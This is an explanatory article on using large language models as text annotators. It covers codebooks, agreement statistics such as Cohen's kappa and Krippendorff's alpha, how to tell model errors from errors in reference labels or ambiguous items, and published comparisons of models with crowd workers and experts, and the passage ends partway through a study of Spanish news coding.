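# Large language models as annotators: their errors compared with human experts, and how to design annotation around them

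## Annotation, annotators and measures of agreement

Annotation means assigning labels to items such as texts, transcripts or images according to stated definitions. A political scientist may want to know which reports in a news archive describe riots, or a university may want to score student answers against a list of criteria. Researchers used to train assistants to do this or hire workers online. Since 2023 many have turned to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. An LLM annotator is an LLM prompted to read an item and reply with a label.

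Engineers use labels to train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort the rest. Social scientists use them as measurements, such as the number of riots in a district, for statistical analysis. AI developers use them to score AI systems by having someone mark each of a model's answers as correct or incorrect, fluent or clumsy. This last use has grown quickly since 2022, and researchers document it poorly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. It found that papers that used annotators to score model output left out how they were recruited, paid and trained more often than papers that used annotators to build datasets. When an LLM does the scoring, the usual term is "LLM-as-a-judge", which *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025)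 treats as a special case of annotation by LLM.

### Codebooks and procedure

Annotators work from a codebook, which contains written definitions, rules and examples for each label. They need one because the same word can cover different things in different projects. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, does not. An annotator who relied on the everyday meaning of "protest" would therefore mislabel these rallies under at least one of the two definitions.

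A full codebook entry has the label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what the label includes and excludes, and examples of both. In a codebook for political violence in Pakistan that Halterman and Keith reformatted, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent, and neither side may be a state force. Students fighting the police therefore count as a "violent political demonstration", which an annotator could not infer from the word "riot" alone.

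*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes how a careful project runs. In a pilot, the project leaders or a few experts label a small sample chosen for its hard cases and rewrite the codebook wherever it proves inadequate. They then train the annotators by going through the codebook and discussing practice items with them. The annotators label the data in batches, with at least two people labeling each item independently. After each batch, the leaders measure agreement and inspect some of the labels. If the quality is too low, they retrain people, revise the codebook or send the batch back. Adjudication comes last. A majority vote, a discussion or an expert's decision settles each disputed item and produces its reference label, often called the gold label.

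For their own audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people read each paper, discuss their differences and call in a third if they could not agree. This was expensive. Labelling 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers took about €6,300 of staff time, or nearly €90 a task.

Many projects do less, or at least report less. Of the dataset papers with human annotation that Klie and colleagues examined, 22% mentioned a pilot and 18% mentioned annotator training. The later audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that training was reported for almost the same share, 18.7%, although 86.5% of the tasks had some statement of the annotators' expertise.

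The omission matters because annotators learn conventions in training that are never written down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook that sorts statements about European Union summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes. After several rounds of training and revision, the original team reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Independent coders who had only the released codebook reached about 0.43. Like those coders, an LLM annotator gets only the written text. Most of the political science studies replicated for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had not even published their codebooks, so the replicators had to reconstruct them from the articles.

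### Crowd workers, trained annotators and experts

Crowd workers do short tasks through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They usually get brief instructions, and project leaders guard against careless work by assigning several workers to each item and including questions with known answers. Trained annotators have learned a particular codebook. They are often students or research assistants, and sometimes contractors who annotate for a living but don't specialize in the subject. Experts, such as physicians annotating medical notes, know the subject itself. They also need training. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which training raised agreement, and note that experts may know the field well but know nothing about the project. "Expert" here means someone who knows both the field and the project.

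Whether a model is "better than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. Beating crowd workers means beating the cheapest labour available, which may be enough for a simple task. Matching trained annotators is a stronger result, because they are the people who would otherwise apply the codebook. Claims to beat experts need even more care, because experts usually supply the reference labels, and a model scored against an expert's labels cannot outscore that expert. The result also depends on whether the model is compared with one person or with a panel's combined vote, which is usually more accurate.

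### How an LLM annotates

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends dividing the prompt into two messages. A standing instruction (the system prompt) gives the background, the task and the required form of the answer, and a second message (the user prompt) contains the item. A short program sends both to the model, stores the label it returns and moves on to the next item. The method is called "zero-shot" if the prompt includes no labelled examples and "few-shot" if it includes a few.

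Halterman and Keith's prompt for the Pakistan data contained a one-line role, the entries for all twelve event types, a news story and a reminder to answer only with the name of a label. In one story, schoolboys demonstrated for the release of a detained student, and there were scuffles and firing when they met security forces at a barricade. Mistral-7B, a small open model, returned the label for a violent political demonstration but added a paragraph of explanation despite the reminder. The program kept only the part that matched a valid label.

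Most researchers send one text and ask one question at a time, so that earlier items cannot influence later ones. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested whether combining texts and questions in one request lowers accuracy. Coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 requests if each carries one text and one variable, and 4,000 if each carries 25 texts and all four variables. On 3,962 tweets, six of the eight models tested lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets in a prompt. Two small OpenAI models lost between 27 and 36 points at much larger batch sizes. The texts were short and in English, so the result may not hold for long transcripts.

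Models also have a "temperature" setting that controls how random their output is. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, ran ChatGPT twice on the same texts and got the same label 91% of the time at the default temperature and 97% at a low one. Their trained annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time. These figures are not really comparable, since two runs of one model share the same interpretation of the codebook, while two people may disagree because the codebook is ambiguous.

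### Agreement between annotators

Suppose two coders decide whether each of the same 100 items belongs to a category. They agree that 5 items belong and 85 do not. They disagree on the other 10, and each coder marks 5 of those as belonging.

| | Coder B: positive | Coder B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: positive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: negative | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

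Their raw agreement is 90%, which sounds good. But two people who each marked 10 items at random would also agree on most of them, simply because most labels are negative. The chance that both say "positive" is 0.10 × 0.10, the chance that both say "negative" is 0.90 × 0.90, and the sum is 0.82. Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

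Chance leaves 18 points of agreement to earn, and the coders earned 8 of them.

If half the items had been positive and the coders had still differed on 10, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Critics have long objected that kappa and related measures are sensitive to prevalence, the share of items that belong to the category, and *Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales* (2012) lists this among the debated points. With very rare categories, the values can become meaningless. Kunilovskaya and colleagues got a negative value for one field because almost no paper reported it. In the example above, though, the low kappa reflects a real problem for anyone who needs the positive items, whatever the raw agreement, because the coders disagreed about 10 of the 15 items that at least one of them marked as positive.

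Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha pools the labels of all coders, which in this example gives 20 positive and 180 negative. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ 18.1% of the time. The coders differed on 10% of items, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or 0.45. Alpha is practical because it allows any number of coders, missing labels, and ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

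Kappa and alpha differ when one coder says yes more often than the other. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two reviewers screened 15 studies and agreed on 10. In all five disagreements, the same reviewer wanted to include the study. Kappa was 0.39 and alpha was 0.34. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own rate of saying yes, so it penalizes a consistent difference between coders less than alpha does.

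Standards for acceptable agreement differ. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.44 is "moderate". Krippendorff asks for an alpha of at least 0.8, allows tentative conclusions down to 0.667 and regards anything lower as unreliable. Klie and colleagues point out that all such cut-offs are arbitrary and that the right one depends on the task. Even high agreement does not prove that labels are right, because coders can consistently apply the same mistaken reading of the codebook.

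### Scores against a reference label

Agreement measures treat the annotators as equals. When one set of labels counts as correct, other measures become available. Take Coder A in the table above as the reference and Coder B as a model:

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all items on which the model matches the reference | 90/100 = 90% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true positives that the model finds | 5/10 = 50% |
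| Specificity | Share of true negatives that the model leaves unflagged | 85/90 = 94% |
| Precision | Share of the model's positives that are true positives | 5/10 = 50% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.50 |

A model that answered "negative" to everything would also have 90% accuracy, but its sensitivity and kappa would both be zero. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide when the category of interest is rare, as it often is.

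Precision also depends on prevalence. If 500 of 1,000 items are positive, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly flags 450 items and wrongly flags 50, so its precision is 90%. If only 50 are positive, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95, and its precision falls to 32% even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Precision measured on a balanced test set will therefore overstate precision on an archive where the category is rare.

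With more than two categories, researchers compute precision, recall and F1 for each category, and often average the F1 scores into a "macro F1" that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. The separate figures are more informative. When Tai and Li ran an open Llama model on the Pakistan codebook, the category for government attacks on civilians had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46. The model was usually right when it used that label, but it missed more than half of the cases. Researchers calculate all these scores as if the reference labels were correct, but those labels can be wrong.

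### The first comparisons

The debate over replacing human annotators dates from the spring of 2023, when Gilardi and colleagues gave the same codebooks to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and to crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, for 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. Accuracy was measured against the labels of trained political science students, on texts where two students had agreed. Because the students' labels were the standard, the study could not show whether ChatGPT was better or worse than trained annotators, although Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, cite it as showing that ChatGPT did not outperform them. Weeks later Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers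 in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, avoided this problem by choosing a task with a known answer, the party of the American politician who wrote a tweet. The journal version, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024), reports that GPT-4 got 93.4% of 500 tweets right. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83.0%, or 86.0% by majority vote, and ten crowd workers scored 85.4% with their answers combined. The two experts in the 2023 version did not specialise in American politics. Nobody worked from a codebook in either version, so the results show how well annotators infer a fact from context but are little evidence of how well they apply a researcher's definitions. Newer models have long since replaced both gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

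## When a disagreement with experts is an error

When a model's label differs from the reference label, either label may be wrong. The item may also be ambiguous, meaning that competent annotators using the same codebook reasonably disagree about it, or the codebook may lack a rule that settles the case. The cause matters because a better model would fix only the model's own mistakes.

### One comment, four explanations

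Suppose researchers sort online comments by whether the writer favours stricter immigration policy, opposes it or takes no position. One comment reads, "Great idea, build another wall. The last one worked so well." The experts label it "opposes" and the model labels it "favours".

| Cause | How it could produce this mismatch | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The sarcasm is plain and the codebook asks for the intended meaning, but the model took the praise literally | New experts who see neither label choose "opposes" |
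| Reference error | Earlier in the thread the writer calls walls too soft and demands mass deportations, and the experts overlooked this | New experts who read the whole thread choose "favours" |
| Ambiguous item | There is no thread, and the writer may think walls are pointless or think they are too weak | New experts split, and still differ after discussing it |
| Unclear codebook | Everyone agrees about what the writer meant, but no rule states whether to label the literal wording or the intention | The split disappears once the project leaders add a rule |

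Ambiguous items and codebook gaps are easy to confuse because both make careful people disagree. In practice, they differ in whether a rule would help, but even that isn't always clear. For example, a rule that all doubtful comments count as "no position" would make annotators agree without making it any clearer what the writers thought.

Agreement scores don't distinguish model errors from human errors or differences in interpretation. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a majority vote of three models matched the consensus of crowd workers well on clearly defined categories of harmful posts about US elections, but less well on satire. The models may have missed the jokes, but some of the crowd workers may have missed them too, and people may also differ about what counts as satire.

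Researchers can learn more by reading the individual disagreements. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* compares a model's labels with those of pharmacists on 200 incident reports, of which eight were labelled differently. In two of these, the model misread a term, for example by mistaking the name of a sales catalogue for a drug. In two others, it applied the rules in its prompt strictly, while the pharmacists gave weight to wider problems of organisation or communication, which suggests that they used considerations missing from the prompt. The researchers found the other four ambiguous or open to more than one reasonable conclusion. Only two of the eight therefore look like plain model errors. The researchers attributed none of the eight to a pharmacist's mistake, but they used the pharmacists' labels as the standard. Reviewing only the disagreements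 also can't reveal errors in the 192 reports on which the model and the pharmacists agreed.

### Dividing the error between the task and the model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself, without examining every mismatch. Their method is for ordered categories, such as a grammar score from 1 to 4. They first sort errors by distance from the reference label. One step away is a "boundary" error, and two or more steps away is a "conceptual" error. If the reference is 3, a model that answers 2 may only place the line between 2 and 3 differently. A model that answers 1 has more likely misinterpreted the sentence or the scale.

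They then divide each kind of error between the task and the model. For this they need new annotators, who had no part in making the reference labels and who get the same instructions as the model. Let H be the share of items on which these annotators make a boundary error, and M the share on which the model does. Then:

task-driven error = M × H / (H + M)

model-specific error = M − task-driven error = M² / (H + M)

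The same calculation applies to conceptual errors. If the annotators err on 10% of items and the model on 30%, the formula attributes 7.5 percentage points of the model's error to the task and 22.5 to the model. The rationale is that if suitable people also make errors, the task must be part of the cause.

Xu and colleagues tried this on four public education datasets. Annotators had sorted learning objectives into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy (a ranking of thinking skills from recall to creation) and teaching moves in tutoring dialogues into four levels. They had also sorted teachers' replies into three levels by how far each reply built on a student's remark, and learners' sentences into four grades of grammatical correctness. The researchers drew 150 items from each dataset, with equal numbers per category, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 label them. The new annotators, two graduate students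 in education, labelled 40 of the 150 items in each task. The main results use only 20 of those 40, but the pattern of errors was similar with 30 and 40.

GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Nearly all the improvement was in model-specific error, while task-driven error changed by less than one percentage point on each task. Changing the prompt, even tuning it on up to 300 labelled examples, also left task-driven error about the same. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts do little to reduce errors caused by ambiguity in the task, and that a cheap test with a small model can show roughly how accurate any model could become.

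That conclusion is too strong, because the formula would produce much of this stability whatever had caused the errors. Here is what it gives if the human error rate stays at 10% while the model improves:

| Model's error rate | Assigned to the task | Assigned to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.0% | 32.0% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the model's error rate falls from 30% to 20%, model-specific error falls by 9.2 points and task-driven error by 0.8. The calculation does not account for whether any item was ambiguous. Task-driven error cannot exceed the human error rate, and it changes slowly as long as the model errs much more often than people do. It shrinks to zero for a model that makes no errors, so it does not limit accuracy.

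The formula also ignores which items the errors fall on, because it compares only error rates. If the students mislabel items 1 to 8 out of 40 and the model mislabels items 33 to 40, they have no errors in common, but the formula still assigns half of the model's errors to the task because the two rates are equal. The students might have been careless about one kind of item while the model lacked the knowledge for another. The students' items came from the same 150 that the models labelled, so it is possible to check directly how often the students and a model miss the same item and whether they choose the same wrong label. Shared errors still would not prove that an item is ambiguous, because the students and the model would also appear to share an error if they were right and the reference label was wrong.

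The human sample is also very small. An annotator who errs on 4 of 20 items has an observed error rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. Adding a second annotator reduces this uncertainty less than doubling the number of items would, because both annotators labelled the same items.

The division by distance has better support than the division by source. The students ranked the four tasks by how clear the boundaries and the concepts felt, and they made more errors of the corresponding kind on the tasks they found less clear. The distinction also seems useful. Tuning the prompt with 200 labelled examples helped a great deal on the task about teachers' replies, where the students' errors were mostly boundary errors, but prompting helped very little on teaching moves, where the errors were mostly conceptual. With only four tasks, this evidence is only suggestive,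 and distance means less for teaching moves, which have no obvious order, than for grammar scores.

The same set of categories can also be more ambiguous in one task than in another. The two students who labeled Xu and colleagues' learning objectives with Bloom's taxonomy reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts used the same taxonomy on 85 medical exam questions and reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.12. All three agreed on 11 questions, and 17 had no majority label. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. The researchers still used a consensus of these experts as the reference for three LLMs. A model that disagrees with such a reference may well be wrong, but the disagreement is weak evidence that it is.

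### Errors in the reference labels

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) re-examined the items on which models and annotators disagreed. Crowd workers had labelled each of 200 sentences about the minimum wage as an argument for it, an argument against it or no argument. GPT-4o matched 84.5% of these labels, and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, matched 82.5%. At least one of the models disagreed with the annotators on 46 sentences.

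| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the annotators | 31 | 35 |
| Annotators wrong, model right | 13 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 4 |
| Model wrong, annotators right | 17 | 21 |

Most of the mismatches were the models' errors, but the annotators were wrong in two out of five mismatches with GPT-4o. GPT-4o more often answered "no argument", and it was often right, because many sentences sounded argumentative but did not show which side they supported without the surrounding discussion.

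Counting the 13 annotator errors in GPT-4o's favour raises its accuracy from 84.5% to 91%. Pietroń and colleagues warn against this figure because they did not check the 169 sentences on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed. Each shared mistake among those would lower the model's true accuracy, and 13 of them, about 8% of the 169, would bring it back to 84.5%. The researchers suspect that shared mistakes are rare, since the sentences on which everyone agrees are probably easier, but they had no data on this.

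The same problem arises in evaluating diagnostic tests, where medical researchers use the term discrepancy analysis for applying a further test only to the patients on whom a new test and an imperfect reference disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, notes that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. Some annotation projects do it anyway. For *Beyond human gold standards*, two people classified medical abstracts and a third settled their disagreements. Where more than four LLMs agreed on a different answer, a fourth reviewer revised the human label after seeing the models' justifications. The researchers called the result the "platinum standard" and scored everything against it. This procedure can correct real errors, but it changes labels only where models disagreed with them, and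 the reviewer sees the models' justifications. A fairer check would take a random sample of all items, including those on which everyone agreed, and hide who gave which label.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* by checking every item in their samples. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets of English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "every student passed". Two reviewers trained in logic each examined half of the items and then checked the other's half.

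| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong reference formula | 42.5% | 42% |
| Ambiguous sentence | 17.8% | 51% |
| Both ambiguous and wrong | 13.5% | 19% |

A sentence counted as ambiguous if it had several defensible translations that were not logically equivalent. The formula given for an ambiguous sentence could still be wrong, as it was for 37 of the 49 ambiguous sentences in FOLIO (last row). The two reviewers initially disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous on 10% of FOLIO items and 13% of MALLS items.

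After the corrections, the measured accuracy of three models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, went from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO, and to 82.7% when Brunello and colleagues left out the ambiguous sentences. Some of the gain may come from the corrected list of symbols that the models also received. These error rates are probably far higher than those of ordinary annotation, because a formula can go wrong in many places and GPT-4 had written the MALLS formulas, although people had supposedly checked the ones in the test set. FOLIO also has simple labels for whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and 8.4% of them were wrong. The reviewers found no wrong formulas in a third dataset, where instructors had validated students' formulas with an automatic tool.

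When annotators choose for themselves what to mark, a model's annotations can also be correct and still agree poorly with human ones. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six models mark passages in texts and assign each a category, such as a contradiction of the source data or a propaganda technique. The researchers judged 216 of these annotations without knowing which model had made them, and found 49.5% fully correct. Those correct annotations overlapped with the human ones by only 24% of characters, or 51% if the category did not have to match. Scoring the models against the human annotations would therefore have counted much of their correct work as error.

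Kasner and colleagues therefore examined 108 human annotations in the same way, from crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, and found 45.3% correct. The models were about as reliable as these workers, but neither group was very reliable. The comparison is rough, since the human sample covered only one of the two tasks and one researcher judged each annotation. It also leaves out anything the annotators missed, because the check covered only what they marked.

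Models often found a real problem but gave it the wrong category, or marked rounded numbers as misleading. Kasner and colleagues think fuller guidelines could fix both errors. But a model that reported missing wind-speed data when the data were there had misread its input.

The researchers in the argument and span studies rechecked labels from crowd workers, so these error rates may not apply to experts. But careful expert procedures also leave errors. For *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained evaluators independently extracted information from articles and an expert settled their disagreements. About a third of the "data sharing" labels that the researchers audited still needed correction, mostly because people had understood the definition differently. Statistical methods can allow for errors in the reference labels if someone has estimated how common they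 are.

### Gaps in the codebook

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a codebook that was not specific enough. Twenty-four linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks by the kind of evaluation they expressed. "Affect" was for feelings, "Judgement" for assessments of people's behaviour or character, and "Appreciation" for assessments of things. The guidelines required students to consider the overall evaluative meaning of a sentence, but had no rule on whether explicit or implied evaluation should decide the label.

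The students therefore labelled the same sentences differently. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one chose Appreciation, since the speaker is assessing a period of time, and another chose Judgement. Imamovic and colleagues prefer Appreciation but accept that the sentence may also imply a judgement of the people responsible. One student read "We have knowledge" as a plain statement of fact, and another read it as implied praise. In a longer sentence about biologists who get "furious" because there is "absolutely" no evidence of life beyond Earth, one student labelled only the first half and another only the second. Rules for implied meaning and sentences with several clauses would settle most of these cases.

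Other disagreements were ordinary mistakes. When a speaker mentioned people who "didn't really like the music", one student chose Affect, although the guidelines restricted that label to the speaker's own feelings. This choice was an error because it broke a rule, whereas the students who disagreed over the weird century had no rule to settle the matter.

Imamovic and colleagues also had three open models label the sentences. Their reference was the work of one senior linguist, who had labelled 440 sentences. The table gives average Krippendorff's alphas:

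| | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and senior linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The researchers conclude that the models did better than the students on the three categories. However, all of these values are far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, and the comparison favours the models. The second row measures agreement among three people, two students and the linguist, so disagreement between the students lowers it, while each model row compares only two annotators. With a single expert and an open question about implied meaning, a higher score may only mean that a model's reading was closer to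 that linguist's. A second expert could have shown how much the linguist's labels depended on personal interpretation.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much apparent model error can come from the codebook. Two experts spent six months developing a codebook for tutoring transcripts. When LLMs applied it, their combined labels matched the experts' own on 57.8% of test items. An LLM separately revised the experts' first draft, using the experts' labels and explanations for disputed cases, and with that version the match rose to 64.9%. The reference labels were the same both times, so about seven points of what looked like model error came from the written instructions. As with the codebook on European Union summits, the experts had presumably learned distinctions that they never wrote down. More than a third of the labels still did not match,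 and the experiment does not show how many of those were model errors.

### What the label is for

Whether a mismatch is an error also depends on what the researchers want to measure. Researchers could use the comment about the wall for three purposes, each with a different right answer.

The people using the labels may want to know a fact, such as what the writer of a post believed. The writer could tell them, or other posts might make it clear. Experts can get such facts wrong when a model gets them right, as in the earlier study where GPT-4 guessed politicians' parties better than researchers did.

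They may instead want the verdict of an expert protocol, such as whether the comment counts as opposition under their codebook. No fact outside the protocol settles this. A model can apply the rules more consistently than a single tired expert, but it can hardly be more correct than the panel that wrote the rules and discussed the case, unless the panel has overlooked something or broken its own rules. If the panel remains split, an accurate label records the split, and such items are good candidates for human review.

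Finally, they may want to know how a population sees the comment, for example what share of readers would find it hostile to immigrants. If 60% would, the correct answer is 60%, rather than "hostile" or "not hostile", and a majority vote would lose that figure.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that models can beat individual people at estimating such shares, even people who belong to the group in question. The argument is statistical. Take a comment that 30% of women would find toxic. If a researcher asks one woman for her own opinion, she answers yes or no, which amounts to an estimate of 100% or 0%. The average squared error of that estimate is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model that always estimates 50% is off by 20 points every time, but its squared error is only 0.04. Averaging the answers of k women reduces their error to 0.21/k, so it takes six women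 to beat this rather poor model. In general, one model estimate is better than one person's opinion when

(model's bias)² + model's variance < variance of opinion within the group

The test used 120 online comments. For each one, at least 50 American crowd workers from the target group had rated whether they personally found it toxic, and the average of their ratings served as the reference. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The models were also more accurate than individual people asked to guess the group's view, who tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic.

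This is an advantage over small samples of people, and it does not mean that the models understand the group better than its members do. A large enough sample of members will be more accurate than the models, which is why the researchers could use one as the reference. The advantage also shrinks for some groups. On a separate set of safety ratings, an open OpenAI model's error grew as the target group became more specific, and was generally larger for less common groups. People were better than most of the models at predicting how the views of men and non-binary people would differ on a given comment.

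Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, often made the estimates worse. Amin and colleagues concluded from the models' written reasoning that the models tended to drift from estimating what people think, as they had been asked to do, to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

An average can also hide how opinions are split. For a yes-or-no question it gives the split within the group, but on a five-point scale an average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half the group chose 1 and the other half chose 5. Pooling several groups also hides the differences between them. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) therefore estimates how labels are distributed across demographic groups. It combines model labels with a small number of human labels, and collects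 more of the human labels from the groups whose views the model predicts worst. On ratings of politeness and offensiveness, this improved the estimates for those groups compared with spreading the human labels evenly.

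## How accurate models are compared with experts

The results of published comparisons between models and people vary widely. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, a review of how researchers use models to code interviews and similar material, found agreement between models and human coders ranging from 36% to 99%. Such studies use different tasks, prompts and models, but much of the conflict between their results comes from differences in the people and the scoring method.

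### Expert-labelled datasets in finance, law and biomedicine

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), Tseng, Chen and colleagues tested models on five datasets that specialists had labelled by consensus. They drew 200 items from each dataset and gave the models the original annotation guidelines. Four models answered directly, and two (o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) were reasoning models. The table gives accuracy with a plain prompt.

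| Dataset and task | Labels | Best of four non-reasoning models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD: how two names in a financial document are related | 22 | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| FOMC: whether a sentence signals tighter or looser monetary policy | 3 | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| CUAD: type of clause in a contract | 32 | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| FoDS: function of a passage in a legal decision | 7 | 47.0% | 46.5% |
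| CODA-19: role of a segment in a research abstract | 5 | 79.5% | 84.5% |

The non-reasoning models averaged between 64% and 69% accuracy across the five datasets. Asking them to think step by step lowered accuracy in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. It also lowered every model's average by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Having a model review its own answer, or taking a majority vote over five attempts, made little difference. None of these techniques raised the best score on the legal passages above 47.5%.

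The two reasoning models averaged 72% and 73% accuracy. Tseng and colleagues compared each of them with the best non-reasoning result on each dataset, with and without step-by-step prompting, and found a significant gain in only 2 of 20 tests. The small samples weaken this as evidence against reasoning models. With 200 items, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the tests could easily miss a real gain of five points. Comparing the reasoning models with whichever older model happened to do best on each dataset also made a gain harder to find.

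Tseng and colleagues conclude that models fall short of human experts, but they did not measure how a single expert would score. The reference labels were the consensus of several specialists, each of whom would also have missed some of them. A score of 47% on the legal passages could mean that the model is far worse than a lawyer, or that lawyers working alone also find these passages hard to classify. All six models are also several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

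### Studies in which models scored higher than people

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested people and models on the same set of 174 uses of "they" in Reddit comments. Annotators decided whether each "they" referred to a group, to any member of a class (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. Hartmann, a linguist, supplied the reference labels, and a colleague's independent labels agreed with them at a kappa of 0.83. Each of the 73 human participants labelled 48 items, while more than 40 combinations of model and prompt labelled the full set.

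| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single person, a local linguistics student | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3, an open model, with web search | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with web search | 91.7% |
| Majority vote of 48 people (local students and crowd workers who reported language expertise) | 86.2% |
| Local linguistics students, average | 80.8% |
| Crowd workers with no reported expertise, average | 69.0% |
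| Crowd workers who reported language expertise, average | 68.5% |

The scores in the top two rows are both inflated by selection. The top person was the best of 73 and made about two mistakes on 48 items, which a slightly weaker annotator could match with some luck. Kimi K3 was the best of more than 40 configurations. It is more useful to compare the leading models, which all scored above 90%, with the linguistics students, who averaged 81% and are the kind of people a researcher would hire for this job. There were only seven students, but a gap of more than ten points is hard to explain by chance alone.

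Self-reported expertise can also be a poor guide to performance. Hartmann's crowd workers who reported expertise in English did no better than those who didn't. The local students were nearly all non-native speakers and still scored higher than the native-speaking crowd workers, although the difference was not statistically significant. Imamovic and colleagues, whose students agreed poorly about evaluative language, list as a weakness that all their annotators were non-native speakers. Hartmann's result makes non-native status a less convincing explanation for poor agreement, at least among advanced students.

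Two features of the design favoured the models. Hartmann left out truly ambiguous items, and the instructions oddly classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, a rule that models followed and many people did not. The rule explains very little of the gap, though. Accepting the other answer raised the average of the 20 best-performing participants only from 78.5% to 79.7%.

*LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) used longer texts, 210 Spanish news articles of about 500 words on average, about a programme to pay off the debts of Spanish municipalities. Annotators listed and counted the municipalities in each article, decided whether it criticised the municipal government, and identified who made the criticism and who was its target. The researchers produced the reference labels themselves. Two of them coded each article, and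 others settled disagreements. They then compared 146 students at a Spanish university with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

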